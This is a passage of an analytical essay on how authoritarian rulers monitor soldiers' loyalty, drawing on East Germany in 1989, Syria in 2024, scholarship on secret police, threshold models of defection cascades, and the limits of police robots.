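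*„Keine Gewalt!“* gives more weight to the crowd's size and the appeals for non-violence. This fits well with the sequence in Leipzig, where the police attacked crowds of 4,000 and of up to 20,000 but withdrew from one of 70,000. The number of demonstrators affects a policeman's safety and his guess about who will be in power next month, and monitoring him does not change that number.

The loss of Moscow's support must also have mattered, since East German leaders could no longer count on Soviet troops to rescue them as in 1953. But Soviet policy was much the same on 2 and 7 October, when police beat demonstrators, as on 9 October, so the loss of support better explains why the regime was weak that autumn than why it gave way that evening. It could also have made the leaders more hesitant without changing the minds of the men deployed on the streets.

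In *Die nationale Volksarmee der DDR in der friedlichen Revolution im Herbst 1989*, a sympathetic account of the army, Klein argues that soldiers had come to see themselves as the army of the people, and that this ruled out using them at home. He stresses that nobody turned weapons on the population. Soldiers did serve as auxiliary police in Dresden, so they would do some kinds of internal work, but they may still have been unwilling to shoot. If Klein is right, political education backfired, because the regime itself had taught soldiers that they served the people.

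### Did the leadership know?

Historians disagree about how well the Stasi informed the party. Münkel concludes that a lack of information cannot explain the failure, since the Stasi knew the public mood and the opposition's plans in detail. Popplewell argues in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (1992) that the Stasi gave the party a distorted picture, because it shared the party's ideological blind spots and thought that presenting party policy more vigorously would reduce discontent.

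Distinguishing the reports by who received them resolves much of this disagreement. Münkel finds that the more realistic analyses of public discontent appeared mainly in the reports on public mood, which the Stasi normally kept for its own top officials. The reports it routinely sent to the party more often blamed Western influence. A former Stasi analyst quoted by Popplewell also said that each level condensed the reports from below until headquarters no longer received the original information. For example, a soldier's remark that he would not hit his neighbour could easily reach Berlin as "wavering attitudes".

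The Stasi withheld some bad news from the leadership during the crisis. On 10 October it prepared a long report for several members of the Politburo on the demonstrations in Leipzig, Dresden and Magdeburg, but Werner Irmler, who ran the evaluation group that wrote it, had it distributed only inside the ministry. Three days later, the Stasi sent two mood reports to eight members of the Politburo, including Honecker and Krenz. One said that even the regime's supporters had some sympathy for the Neues Forum, the main opposition group, and criticised the leadership's hesitancy. Münkel thinks these reports were distributed unusually widely probably because of the power struggle that ended in Honecker's removal. If so, politics inside the leadership helped determine which warnings reached it.

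Honecker received 50 of the evaluation group's domestic reports in 1989 before his fall. His handwritten marks show that he looked at them, but it is uncertain whether he took them seriously. The Politburo's minutes from that year refer directly to only one such report, about the opposition's plans for the May local elections. Mielke also briefed Honecker in private, though, so Honecker may have heard more than the minutes show.

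Routine statistics could mislead the Stasi too. Its weekly report for 10 to 16 October counted 135 cases of hostile slogans and leaflets, down from 232 the week before. In the same week, the Monday crowd in Leipzig grew from 70,000 to 120,000, but the report mentioned the mass demonstrations only in passing. Perhaps people who had once painted slogans at night now felt safe enough to shout them in the street. In an army, complaints to informants might likewise fall just as soldiers begin to speak openly to one another.

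Münkel notes that the Stasi's informant network eroded especially fast that autumn, although reports kept coming. An informant who doubts that the regime will survive has good reason to stop meeting his handler, so a ruler is likely to get less information during a crisis, when he needs it most. The opposition paper telegraph (1989) reported that when at least 200,000 people marched in Leipzig on 23 October, members of the Neues Forum and passers-by formed a chain to protect the Stasi building.

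The evidence therefore favours a combination of explanations. The Stasi detected serious doubts, but its clearest report on the soldiers came too late, and removing the doubters would have been impractical anyway. In Leipzig, the size of the crowd and the silence from Berlin probably mattered more than refusals in the ranks. No one gave the order to fire, so we cannot know how many men would have done so.

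### The Stasi officer who opened the border

On the evening of 9 November, the Politburo member Günter Schabowski announced new travel rules in a way that led East Berliners to believe they could cross the border at once. Many went to the Bornholmer Strasse crossing. The officer in charge, Harald Jäger, asked his superiors for guidance but got none, as Kucharz (2009) reports in *The Man Who Opened the Berlin Wall*. As the crowd grew, he decided to open the barrier.

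Jäger was a Stasi lieutenant colonel, according to The Independent, though he is often described as a border guard, which makes him sound like one of the soldiers the Stasi watched. The Stasi's own staff worked at the checkpoints, while soldiers of the border troops guarded the rest of the Wall, according to Stasi Mediathek. *Die Staatssicherheit im letzten Jahrzehnt der DDR* (Süß, 2022) lists border controls as the responsibility of Main Department VI, separate from the department that watched the army and border troops.

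Jäger's decision therefore suggests that a loyalty check can guarantee little, rather than that informants in the border troops had overlooked a disloyal soldier. Taipei Times (2014) calls him a loyal follower of the regime at the time, and he told The Independent that he had wept that night from humiliation and defeat. An investigator who had judged him loyal the week before would have been right. Even if the regime had replaced every doubtful border guard with a man like him, it could still have lost the crossing.

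It is debatable whether Jäger defected at all, since he had no clear order to hold back the crowd by force. According to Stasi Mediathek, Honecker had also in effect lifted the order to shoot at the border in April 1989. Jäger gave the credit to the citizens who had gathered at the border. His case resembles the withdrawal in Leipzig, where commanders also faced a growing crowd and received no instructions.

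### Syria's army in 2024

Syria's army collapsed far more completely. Rebels began an offensive on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December, while many soldiers abandoned their posts and uniforms. President Bashar al-Assad had several intelligence services that watched the armed forces and each other. On 4 December, after Aleppo had already fallen, he ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers, so he evidently knew that morale was a problem.

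The pay rise does not show whether or when the intelligence services noticed the problem, or what they told Assad. They may have missed it, or they may have reported it to a ruler who could do nothing about it. Like East Germany, Syria had also lost much of its foreign support, because Russia was occupied in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. A soldier who expects to lose may leave even if an informant is watching him. A large surveillance apparatus did not save the regime, but the collapse alone reveals little about how well the intelligence services could judge soldiers' morale.

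### Prevented cascades leave few traces

East Germany and Syria are memorable because their regimes fell. Relying on such cases makes monitoring look less effective than it is. Suppose soldiers might defect in 200 crises, half of them in regimes with dense monitoring. If 60 of the 100 regimes without dense monitoring collapsed, but only 20 of the 100 with it, monitoring would have cut the risk of collapse by two-thirds. A historian who studied only the 80 collapses would miss this, because monitoring would have failed in all 20 of the densely monitored regimes in that sample.

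A historian would also need to count the crises that regimes survived. China's regime survived one in June 1989, when its army, which had political commissars in its units, violently suppressed the protests in Beijing. East Germany's government publicly welcomed the suppression. This case alone does not show that the commissars kept the army obedient, but leaving it out would bias the comparison.

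Counting every quiet year as a success would be just as misleading, because in most years no ruler orders his soldiers to fire on a crowd. East Germany went 36 years after the 1953 uprising without another uprising on that scale, but Soviet troops were there to support the regime for most of that time, so informants alone don't explain the calm.

The available records add to the bias. Historians can read the Stasi's reports because East Germany collapsed and citizens secured the files. A security service that has stopped a mutiny usually keeps its records closed, and those records may mention only that two sergeants were transferred.

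## Who watches the watchers

In the late 1980s, the Stasi department that watched East Germany's army had about one full-time post for every 135 people it was responsible for. A ruler with such a service needs to trust far fewer people than one who relies on the army's own word, but each of them matters more, because a disloyal monitor can hide the disloyalty of hundreds of soldiers or have loyal ones removed. Another layer to watch the monitors would reduce the problem without ending it. At the same ratio, about 16 people could watch the department's staff, but someone would still have to watch those 16.

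Secret police are also unusually hard to watch because they work in secret, have great autonomy, and are experts at catching spies, as Scharpf and Gläßel point out in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2019). When secret police refuse orders, the ruler often falls, because their refusal shows rivals and other security forces how weak he is.

### Politics and corruption

Dragu and Przeworski (2019), in *Preventive Repression*, model the relationship between a ruler and a security agent. The ruler wants to keep power and its benefits, which economists call rents. He depends on the agent for preventive repression, the routine surveillance and arrests that stop opponents from organising. But the agent can exploit his position in two ways. In "politics", he uses his influence to take some of the ruler's rents, for instance by demanding a say in who gets the best posts.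 In "corruption", he enriches himself without reducing the ruler's rents, for instance by extorting money from shopkeepers.

Dragu and Przeworski conclude that a ruler and his agent both do better when politics is the agent's only temptation than when the agent can choose between politics and corruption. The ruler is also more likely to stay in power, although one might expect him to prefer a corrupt agent to a politically ambitious one.

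A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the ruler's rents are worth 1. He has a 90 percent chance of surviving if the agent works hard at repression and a 60 percent chance otherwise, and the agent gains nothing if the ruler falls. The agent can take 0.1 of the rents if he turns to politics and neglects repression. A salary of 0.2 is just enough to prevent this, because hard work then brings him an average of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and politics brings him 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.1), which is also 0.18. After paying the salary, the ruler keeps 0.8 if he survives, so he can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

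Now suppose the agent could instead make 0.2 from corruption. Keeping him at work would take a salary of 0.4 and leave the ruler with an expected 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The ruler can expect 0.6 if he pays the agent nothing and lets him steal, so he tolerates the stealing, even though it cuts his own chance of survival from 90 to 60 percent. The agent loses too, because he can expect only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

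In this example, preventive repression stops protecting the ruler properly once corruption is worth more than about 0.17 to the agent, because the ruler would then have to pay more for the agent's full effort than the extra safety is worth. It also fails if the agent expects to do well under the next ruler. If the agent could count on 0.3 from a successor, the ruler in the politics-only case would have to pay him 0.5 and would do better to accept the risk. Scharpf and Gläßel cite a similar argument by Alexei Zakharov, who expects skilled agents to stay idle when the ruler is in danger because they think any successor will need them.

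Selling clean records is an obvious form of corruption for people who monitor soldiers. An officer with something to hide pays a monitor to remove a flag from their record. The ruler's income is unaffected, and the army looks more loyal in the records. This is an inference from the theory, which does not measure how often real security services do this.

### How communist leaders controlled their secret police

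Stalin repeatedly turned on the men who ran his secret police. Thomson, in *Watching the Watchers* (2024), describes how Genrikh Yagoda, head of the NKVD from 1934, staged show trials of Stalin's rivals but had enough independent power to worry him. Stalin replaced Yagoda in 1936 and later had him shot. The next chief, Nikolai Yezhov, purged Yagoda's officers and ran the Great Terror, until Stalin accused him of planning an assassination. Yezhov's deputy, Lavrentii Beria, worked to undermine him from within the agency and took over in 1938. A deputy who wants his chief's job will watch him closely, but he also has good reason to report plots that don't exist.

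Thomson mainly asks why the secret police grew so differently in six communist countries of central and eastern Europe. In the early 1950s, their sizes were fairly similar, from 0.6 officers per thousand citizens in East Germany to 1.4 in Poland. He attributes the later differences to how united each country's leaders were. As PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, summarises the argument, leaders who can act together can monitor and discipline their security agents, so they can safely make the service stronger. Divided leaders supervise it poorly, which limits its growth.

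Stalin's death in 1953 provided something like a test. Poland changed leaders afterwards, and its secret police shrank and then stagnated. The leaders of East Germany and Romania kept control of their secret police and expanded them, according to Thomson. *Watching the Watchers* attributes the difference to the leadership changes. It shows that the Polish and East German services had followed similar trends before 1953, and argues that a country's chance of such a change did not depend on how strong its secret police were. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it covers few countries. East Germany also had its own reasons to build a large service, including an open border in Berlin until 1961.

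Two of East Germany's ministers for state security turned against the party leader they served. Wilhelm Zaisser, the first minister, joined an attempt to remove Walter Ulbricht in the summer of 1953. Ulbricht survived, dismissed Zaisser and reduced the ministry to a department of the interior ministry for two years. Erich Mielke, minister from 1957 to 1989, kept a suitcase of documents about the time Ulbricht's successor, Erich Honecker, had spent in a Nazi prison. In October 1989, Mielke voted with the rest of the Politburo to remove Honecker. A united leadership can therefore keep the secret police loyal to the group without protecting the leader himself.

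Thomson notes that these leaders, who doubted their own conscripts, also turned to Soviet troops to put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. Few rulers today could count on a foreign army to do the same.

China's leaders faced this problem more recently with Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw the country's domestic security agencies from 2007 to 2012 and became one of its most powerful men. After Xi Jinping took power, the authorities arrested Zhou in a corruption case, and Xi set up a National Security Commission under his own leadership. Tolerating corruption may thus benefit a ruler by giving him a charge to bring against a police chief who becomes too strong.

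### Rival services learn less and use more violence

A ruler can set up several competing security services instead of relying on one police chief. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), argues that this creates a "coercive dilemma". To prevent a coup, a ruler wants uncoordinated services with overlapping duties, staffed from a narrow group he trusts. But a single service that recruits widely is better at dealing with popular unrest because it gathers more information. He cannot fully have both, so he designs his services for the threat he fears most when he comes to power.

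The Stasi was the extreme case of a single large service. Greitens calculates that it had one officer for every 166 East Germans, about ten times the ratio in the early 1950s. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which had four main intelligence agencies and several armed forces, had one internal security employee for every 5,090 people.

Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, explains why rival services gather worse information. Each gains by withholding what it knows, and each spends time watching the others. Suppose a disaffected colonel leaves two traces, neither alarming alone, and each reaches one of the ruler's services at random. A single service will always have both. With four services that never share, the chance that both traces reach the same one is 25 percent. Officers from a narrow group also have few friends or relatives among the people they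 watch, so fewer people confide in them.

Poor information leads to more violence, because a service that doesn't know which man to arrest may arrest fifty. Competition between services adds to the violence. Officers competing to catch the most enemies have reason to invent cases and torture suspects into confessing, and they may also accuse a rival service of disloyalty. Officers also find it easier to hurt strangers than neighbours.

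Most of Greitens's evidence concerns violence against civilians, but one of her examples involves soldiers. Ryszard Kapuściński's account of Ethiopia suggests that rivalry between the police and the army kept officials from telling Emperor Haile Selassie the truth about unrest in provincial garrisons until the unrest had become a revolt. Kapuściński's book is literary, so it is better as an illustration than as proof.

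Splitting the services may still work well for watching generals, because rival services have good reason to look for each other's plots. Greitens acknowledges that a ruler may learn more about threats from his own elite this way. The ruler is more likely to lose information about the lower ranks, since no service gains much by reporting that a company of conscripts is miserable. A ruler who fears a coup may therefore choose a system that gives him no warning when large numbers of soldiers are about to refuse orders.

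Some scholars doubt that the choice is so stark. In a discussion of Greitens's book (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*), Risa Brooks points out that some communist states in eastern Europe had centralised services and prevented coups through close monitoring by the party. Joseph Wright objects that security chiefs can resist a ruler's plans, or overthrow him for trying to carry them out. He also finds the classification inconsistent because, for example, Greitens treats a South Korean merger of several military counter-intelligence units as evidence of fragmentation. Greitens replies that her predictions describe tendencies, and that rulers usually reorganise their services in their first few years, when they are strong enough to do so.

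Argentina is another difficulty for the theory. Greitens gives an average of 1,280 deaths a year under its military rule, compared with 18 in Brazil. Yet according to Scharpf and Gläßel, the Argentine army's Intelligence Battalion 601 coordinated the other services, which had to give it their information. A ruler can evidently have a central service and still use a great deal of violence. But the battalion drew its agents from a narrow group, the army's officers, so the case contradicts only part of the theory.

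### Why weak officers joined Argentina's secret police

From 1975 to 1983, Battalion 601 directed the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of thousands of Argentines. To find out which officers chose such work, Scharpf and Gläßel collected the records of all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 of whom served in the battalion, and compared their class ranks.

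Officers who had done badly at the academy were more likely to serve there. A typical infantry officer had an estimated 2.5 percent chance of serving there if he had finished top of his class and a 9 percent chance if he had finished last. These estimates account for differences in age, branch, schooling and training. The uncertainty is considerable, with plausible ranges of 2 to 4 percent for the top graduate and 5 to 14 percent for the bottom one.

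Scharpf and Gläßel explain this by the army's promotion system, which retired officers who repeatedly failed to advance. Men who graduated near the bottom of their class were less likely to get the advanced training they needed for high rank. Secret police work was unpleasant enough that officers with better prospects avoided it, so weaker officers could use it to prove their commitment. Members of the battalion stayed in the army about 16 months longer than officers from the same years with similar class rankings, and they retired at higher ranks.

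The junta also seems to have used weak graduates' ambition. They were more likely to start in the department that infiltrated organisations and kidnapped people. Within the battalion, agents' rank in their graduating class no longer clearly predicted promotion, but with only 152 agents, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

Class rank explains only a small part of who joined the battalion, and more than nine in ten officers at the bottom of their class never did. Officers could ask to join, but the general staff decided, so some superiors may have used the postings to get rid of men they didn't want. An officer who informs on fellow soldiers also risks losing his friends, which might put off men with good prospects even more, but the Argentine data cannot test this because the battalion mainly hunted civilians.

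A ruler may be happy with weak officers. Scharpf and Gläßel quote a Greek military policeman on his service's recruits: "We want mediocrities." A man with no prospects elsewhere cannot expect much from the next regime, so the ruler in the earlier example could get him to work hard for little reward. The drawback is that the ruler then relies on such people to tell him about his army, having chosen them partly for their lack of other prospects.

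### What ambition does to the truth of reports

Scharpf and Gläßel studied who joined the battalion, not whether its reports were accurate. Career pressure might help, since an officer who fears early retirement may follow up a lead that a more secure colleague would ignore. But if his superiors reward him for finding traitors, he also has a reason to accuse loyal people.

Suppose an officer gains one point towards promotion for each reported traitor his superiors accept, and loses two for each one they discover he made up. If they discover a third of his inventions, he gains nothing from them on average. If they discover only a tenth, each invention earns him an average of 0.7 points. Discovery is likely to be rare in loyalty work, because dismissing the accused man hides the error. A confession under torture can also make an invented case look confirmed.

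Direct evidence shows that police respond to such rewards. Greitens cites a 2007 *Los Angeles Times* report that stations of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had competed to make the most arrests in 24 hours. The department stopped the contests after a public outcry. The report does not show that the arrests were unjustified, but police held these contests even in a place with courts and newspapers, and a secret service that watches soldiers has much less to restrain it.

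Political officers, like the Soviet zampolit, tend to hide discontent, while some other watchers tend to invent treason. A ruler who receives reports from both might read that morale is excellent and that traitors are everywhere. He cannot correct this by averaging the reports, because the hidden discontent and the invented treason concern different people.

### Fewer monitors, each with more power

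Human monitors may invent a conspiracy to win promotion or avoid early retirement. Software that reads soldiers' messages has no such motive. It could also let a ruler replace thousands of monitors with perhaps 20 administrators, whom he could choose himself and pay very well.

The administrators and the officials above them still have careers, however, and each has more power than an ordinary secret policeman. Beria and Zaisser are precedents for the danger from people inside a security service, but there is no public record of a rival using an automated loyalty system to deceive a ruler. The following discussion of software is therefore inferred from how such systems work.

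Whoever sets the criteria decides who looks disloyal. Suppose an interior minister wants to weaken a popular general. He could have the program flag frequent contact with anyone on a list of officers "insufficiently committed to reform", and then add the general to the list. Dozens of the general's friends would get high scores, even though every message in their files was genuine. To notice, the ruler would have to understand the scoring rules and ask who had changed them.

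Even without any scores, a plotter could use the stored data to blackmail officers into joining, because it would include their debts, affairs and private opinions of the ruler. Secret police chiefs like Mielke have long kept files of this kind. But in a human network the secrets are spread among many handlers, while an administrator with full access to the data could search the records of the entire officer corps in an afternoon.

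Suppose 20 officers are planning a coup, and each has an informant near him who notices something. Even if each informant independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, there is only about a 12 percent chance that all 20 will. But if a program searches the officers' messages instead, an administrator who joins the plot can exclude all 20 names from the searches. He could disguise this as a routine precaution, since there are good reasons to keep senior officers' messages away from junior analysts.

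Denouncing loyal officers would also be easy. If a rival added 50 names to the hypothetical test's list of 17,250 mostly loyal men, the list would grow by only 0.3 percent, and nobody would be surprised when the new suspects protested their innocence. An administrator could also insert forged messages, which a language model could write in an officer's own style. An investigator who checked the flag against the same server would find evidence supporting it. To discover the forgery, he would have to compare the server's copy with the messages on the officer's phone or the supposed recipient's.

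A ruler could make all this harder by requiring two officials from different agencies to approve any change to the criteria, and by having the system keep a record of changes that no administrator can erase. He could also plant test cases, such as a trusted officer who pretends to plot, to see whether an alert arrives. These tests would reveal that the program had stopped working, but not that it was ignoring 20 particular people.

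A ruler could also give each of two rival services its own system. Software might ease Greitens's trade-off because both services can receive a full copy of the soldiers' messages, whereas one informant can hardly report everything to two handlers. Both would have the colonel's two traces, and each could expose what the other had left out. If each service had a 10 percent chance of hiding a plot, and the risks were independent, the chance that both would hide it would be 1 percent.

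The risks would be independent only if the systems were separate. If both services bought their software from the same supplier, its engineers could disable both systems with one update. Running two systems would also give two groups of people access to every general's secrets. And if one system flagged a general whom the other cleared, the ruler would need an expert to tell him which was right, and would have to trust that expert. Controlling armed machines raises a similar problem.

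It is hard to tell whether automation would make a ruler safer from his own monitors. He could pay each of 20 monitors far more than he could pay each of thousands, which would make them harder to tempt. But a plotter may need to win over only one administrator instead of a large part of the secret police, and he can promise that person a great deal if he takes power.

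## Early detection compared with replacement by machines

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines has fewer soldiers to watch. Whether this protects him better than finding and removing soldiers who might defect depends largely on how the remaining soldiers react. A worked model can illustrate how each measure affects a cascade of defections, but it can't forecast one because its numbers are invented.

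### A 10-point shock

Imagine a large force whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 100 percent of its members. An order to fire on a crowd then lowers every threshold by 10 points. If a share *r* has already defected, the next round includes everyone whose original threshold was at most *r* + 0.1:

*F*(*r*) = *r* + 0.1

This is always larger than *r*, so the defections continue. Ten percent have defected after the first round, 20 percent after the second, and everyone after the tenth.

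Suppose that before the shock, the security service searches for the 20 percent of the force with the lowest thresholds. It finds and removes 60 percent of them, or 12 percent of the force. Another 8 percent have low thresholds but escaped detection, and the remaining 80 percent have thresholds above 20.

If the ruler leaves the places empty, the soldiers react to the share of the remaining 88 percent who have defected. Only four in ten of the men with low thresholds are still there, so the chain comes to rest where

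0.88*r* = 0.4(*r* + 0.1), which gives *r* = 0.04/0.48 = 8.3%

Once *r* passes 10 percent, all the undetected men with low thresholds have gone and the others begin to follow. The equation then has a second solution:

0.88*r* = 0.08 + (*r* + 0.1 − 0.2), which gives *r* = 0.02/0.12 = 16.7%

This is the tipping point, and some further event could push defections past it.

Suppose instead that the ruler fills the places with ordinary recruits, whose thresholds also run evenly from 0 to 100 and also fall by 10 points. Until 10 percent of the force has defected, *F*(*r*) = 0.52(*r* + 0.1), because recruits with low thresholds have joined the undetected men. At 10 percent, the formula gives 10.4 percent, just enough for the cascade to continue. From there *F*(*r*) = 1.12*r* − 0.008, which stays above *r* until the whole force has defected. But the cascade starts slowly, and after ten rounds only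 about 13 percent have defected, whereas the whole force would have defected by then without any intervention. A ruler might use that time to withdraw the order or send the men back to barracks.

If machines that never defect fill the places, and soldiers count them as members of the force, the chain comes to rest where

*r* = 0.4(*r* + 0.1), which gives *r* = 0.04/0.6 = 6.7%

Above 10 percent, *F*(*r*) = 0.08 + (*r* − 0.1) = *r* − 0.02, which is always less than *r*, so there is no tipping point. Even if a sudden event makes half the force defect, their departure does not persuade anyone else.

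Replacing men with machines hardly changes the number of first defections. Of every 100 original posts, about 7.3 men defect when vacated posts stay empty and 6.7 when machines fill them. Machines make a bigger difference to what happens if something else goes wrong.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how the results change with the size of the shock and the quality of detection. When positions stay empty, the percentages are of the remaining soldiers; otherwise they are of the whole force, including any machines.

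| Shock and detection | Places left empty | Filled by recruits | Filled by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, 60% found | 8.3%, tipping point at 16.7% | everyone | 6.7%, no tipping point |
| 10 points, all found | 0%, tipping point at 50% | 2.5%, tipping point at 40% | 0%, no tipping point |
| 11 points, 60% found | everyone | everyone | 7.3%, no tipping point |
| 25 points, all found | everyone | everyone | every human |

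Perfect detection removes everyone in the original force with a threshold below 20, so none of the remaining soldiers defect first after a 10-point shock. If the vacated places stay empty, the tipping point is 50 percent, where 0.8*r* = *r* − 0.1. If recruits fill them, a few low thresholds return. The recruits' first defections settle at 2.5 percent of the force, where *r* = 0.2(*r* + 0.1), and the tipping point is 40 percent, where *r* = 0.2(*r* + 0.1) + (*r* − 0.1).

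The third row shows the case in which removing 12 percent of the force causes enough resentment among the rest to raise the shock from 10 points to 11. If the places stay empty, all the undetected men with low thresholds defect, and they make up 0.08/0.88 = 9.1 percent of those left. The men with the next-lowest thresholds now need to see only 9 percent defect before they do the same, so the whole force collapses. If machines fill the places, *r* = 0.4(*r* + 0.11), and defections stop at 7.3 percent.

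But machines leave only a small margin too. Once the undetected men with low thresholds have gone, each round adds the shock to the share of the force that has defected and subtracts the share that machines have replaced. If the shock is larger than the share replaced, every human eventually defects. A force with machines in 12 percent of its places can therefore withstand a shock of up to 12 points, compared with about 10.9 points if those places are left empty and 9.6 if recruits fill them. In the last row, machines have replaced 20 percent of the force but the shock is 25 points, so *F*(*r*) = *r* + 0.05 and only the machines remain.

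To survive a 10-point shock in the model, a ruler must find half of the 20 percent with the lowest thresholds if machines replace those he finds, 56 percent if their places stay empty and 62.5 percent if recruits fill them. These rates are demanding, given that the Chicago police model identified 22 percent of the officers with on-duty misconduct.

The cases so far assume that the security service removes no loyal men. If it also removes 5 percent of the men with thresholds above 20 and leaves their places empty, first defections rise from 8.3 to 9.1 percent and the tipping point falls from 16.7 to 13.6 percent. If machines fill those places as well, first defections stay at 6.7 percent and there is still no tipping point. Machines thus make false positives less harmful to the ruler, although the men he dismisses may be angry and know how to use weapons.

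Replacement by machines also looks better if soldiers sometimes act before their thresholds are met. If they err as Macy and Evtushenko assume, with an average error of 3 percent, a 10-point shock at 60 percent detection makes about 99 percent of the remaining men defect when the removed soldiers' places are left empty, whereas defections stop at about 10 percent when machines fill those places.

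A different spread of thresholds greatly reduces this advantage. The earlier company whose thresholds followed a bell curve, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, collapsed after a 5-point shock. Suppose the security service again finds 60 percent of the 20 men with the lowest thresholds before that shock:

| Replacement in the bell-curve company | First defections | Tipping point |
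|---|---|---|
| None, places left empty | 1.4% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary recruits | 1.8% | 12.1% |
| Machines | 1.2% | 13.4% |

In the bell-curve company, all the replacements prevent an immediate collapse, but none of them removes the tipping point. Many soldiers have thresholds close to the average, so once a chain of defections reaches them, they defect faster than a few machines can offset. The first version therefore lacked a tipping point partly because its thresholds were spread evenly. With the bell curve, detection accounts for nearly all the protection against collapse, and it matters little who or what fills the empty places.

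### Changing minds instead of removing people

A ruler could also try to make every soldier less willing to defect. Siegel (2011), in *Non-Disruptive Tactics of Suppression Are Superior*, simulated populations of 1,000 people who take part in protests or insurgencies when enough others do. The simulations compared removing participants with making everyone less inclined to join, for example through jobs or public services. Changing people's inclinations worked better in nearly all cases, and removal could compete only when both methods were extremely effective.

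Removing a soldier can make others more likely to defect, for the same reason that empty places are dangerous. Each person who stays makes up a larger share of what the others see. Suppose a soldier has five close comrades and will leave if at least a quarter of them do. If one defects, that is only 20 percent, so he stays. But if the security service has already removed one of the loyal comrades, one defection among the remaining four is 25 percent, so he leaves.

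In the model with evenly spread thresholds, better pay or treatment that raised every threshold by 2 points would cut the net shock from 10 points to 8. With 60 percent detection and places left empty, first defections would fall to 6.7 percent, the same as with machines, and the tipping point would double to 33.3 percent. Better pay or treatment might be cheaper than buying machines, but it would not remove the tipping point.

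Siegel also tested what happens when removals make people angry. In populations that were initially reluctant to take part, removal often led to more participation than doing nothing, unless the state acted very forcefully. When people were already eager, anger made removal less effective but not counterproductive. If the same holds for soldiers, a purge is most likely to backfire in a mostly loyal force, where most of those flagged are also likely to be innocent.

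In Siegel's model, the state removes people who have already joined in, whereas a security service tries to act earlier, so his comparison is somewhat unfair to early detection. He does find that removing people quickly can reduce the total number the state has to remove, because the first participants have less time to influence others. In *When does repression work?*, he shows that the effects of both repression and angry backlash depend critically on the structure of people's social networks.

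### Would soldiers count machines as comrades?

In the model, machines remove the tipping point only because soldiers include them when judging what share of the force has defected. If soldiers look only at the share of their human comrades who have defected, the equation is the same as when places are left empty. Defections again settle at 8.3 percent, and the tipping point is again 16.7 percent. The ruler would still have his machines after the humans left, but the machines would not have helped stop the chain of defections.

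If soldiers count each machine as half a man, the tipping point is at 33.3 percent of the force as they perceive it. The tipping point disappears only if they count a machine as more than about four-fifths of a man.

How much a machine's obedience counts probably depends on why a soldier is waiting for others to refuse first. If he fears punishment, an armed machine that can stop deserters may matter more to him than another frightened conscript. If he wants to join the winning side, he will consider how much force the ruler still has, including machines. But if he is waiting for people he respects to show him that refusing is right, a machine's obedience is little evidence of whether it is.

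Research on networks has examined members who never change but whom others still count. In Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, the population consists of people who certainly act, people who may act if others do, and people who never act. If *A* people certainly act and *C* may act, Granovetter's rule becomes

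*R*(*t* + 1) = *A* + *C* × *F*(*R*(*t*))

where *R*(*t*) is the number who have acted by time *t*. Machines would belong to the group that never acts. In the simulations, each person looked only at his own contacts. When 44 percent of the population would never act, people who waited for half of their contacts did not start a large cascade, however many others certainly acted. But people who waited for only a fifth of their contacts did so once about 5 percent of the population certainly acted. A large number of machines may therefore do little against soldiers who are almost ready to leave.

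Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues (2015), in *Kinetics of social contagion*, give a formula for the share of members who must be blocked, meaning that they never join, to prevent one person from starting a large cascade in a random network. If soldiers have four close contacts on average and defect when a fifth of those contacts have defected, the formula gives about 42 percent, so placing machines among them at random would be an expensive way to stop a chain.

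The model also allows people to act without waiting for anyone else. In that case everyone who can act eventually does, and blocked members only slow the process down. With an average of seven contacts per person, the spread changes from fast to slow when about 70 percent of members are blocked. Slowing it may be enough for a ruler who expects the protests to fade within a week.

### What police robots can do in late 2026

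The most publicised police robots are still far from replacing riot police. In May 2026, the Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty near a popular lake, according to *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026). They direct traffic, warn cyclists and pedestrians, and answer tourists' questions. When a robot detects a violation, it sends a recording to a police centre, where a human officer decides what to do. The robots run for eight to nine hours a day, so covering one post around the clock would take about three of them.

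Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes a Hangzhou traffic robot that is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms, moves on wheels and has no gun or power of arrest. A determined crowd could probably walk around it or push it over. Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers rather than equipment, but an authoritarian government could change the law much faster than engineers could build a robot able to pull demonstrators out of a moving crowd.

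Singapore plans to have humanoid robots working alongside police officers and other emergency staff by 2028, taking on dangerous and routine tasks, according to Sun's *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (2026). The United States has had few security robot systems for such a large country. The news organisation Proof News counted at least 21 deployed there in the past decade, according to NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026).

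Armed machines are more advanced in war. *Automating the Kill Chain* reports that robot ground vehicles in Ukraine are holding trench lines and carrying out ambushes. But most combat robots there are fully controlled by humans, and the semi-autonomous drones are not much smarter than a guided missile. A ruler willing to kill indiscriminately could use similar machines against a crowd. They would be much less useful for clearing a square without a massacre, and a massacre might turn more soldiers and citizens against him.

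Machines can more easily take over work in which soldiers rarely have to handle people directly, such as patrolling fences, watching streets, recognising faces and locking gates. A ruler could then send his most reliable people to confront protesters in the square, but he would still depend on them. Lian's central objection, in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), to expecting AI to secure autocracies is that surveillance does not enforce a ruler's orders. AI can tell him where the protesters are, but he still needs someone to confront them, and those people can shirk, disobey or defect.

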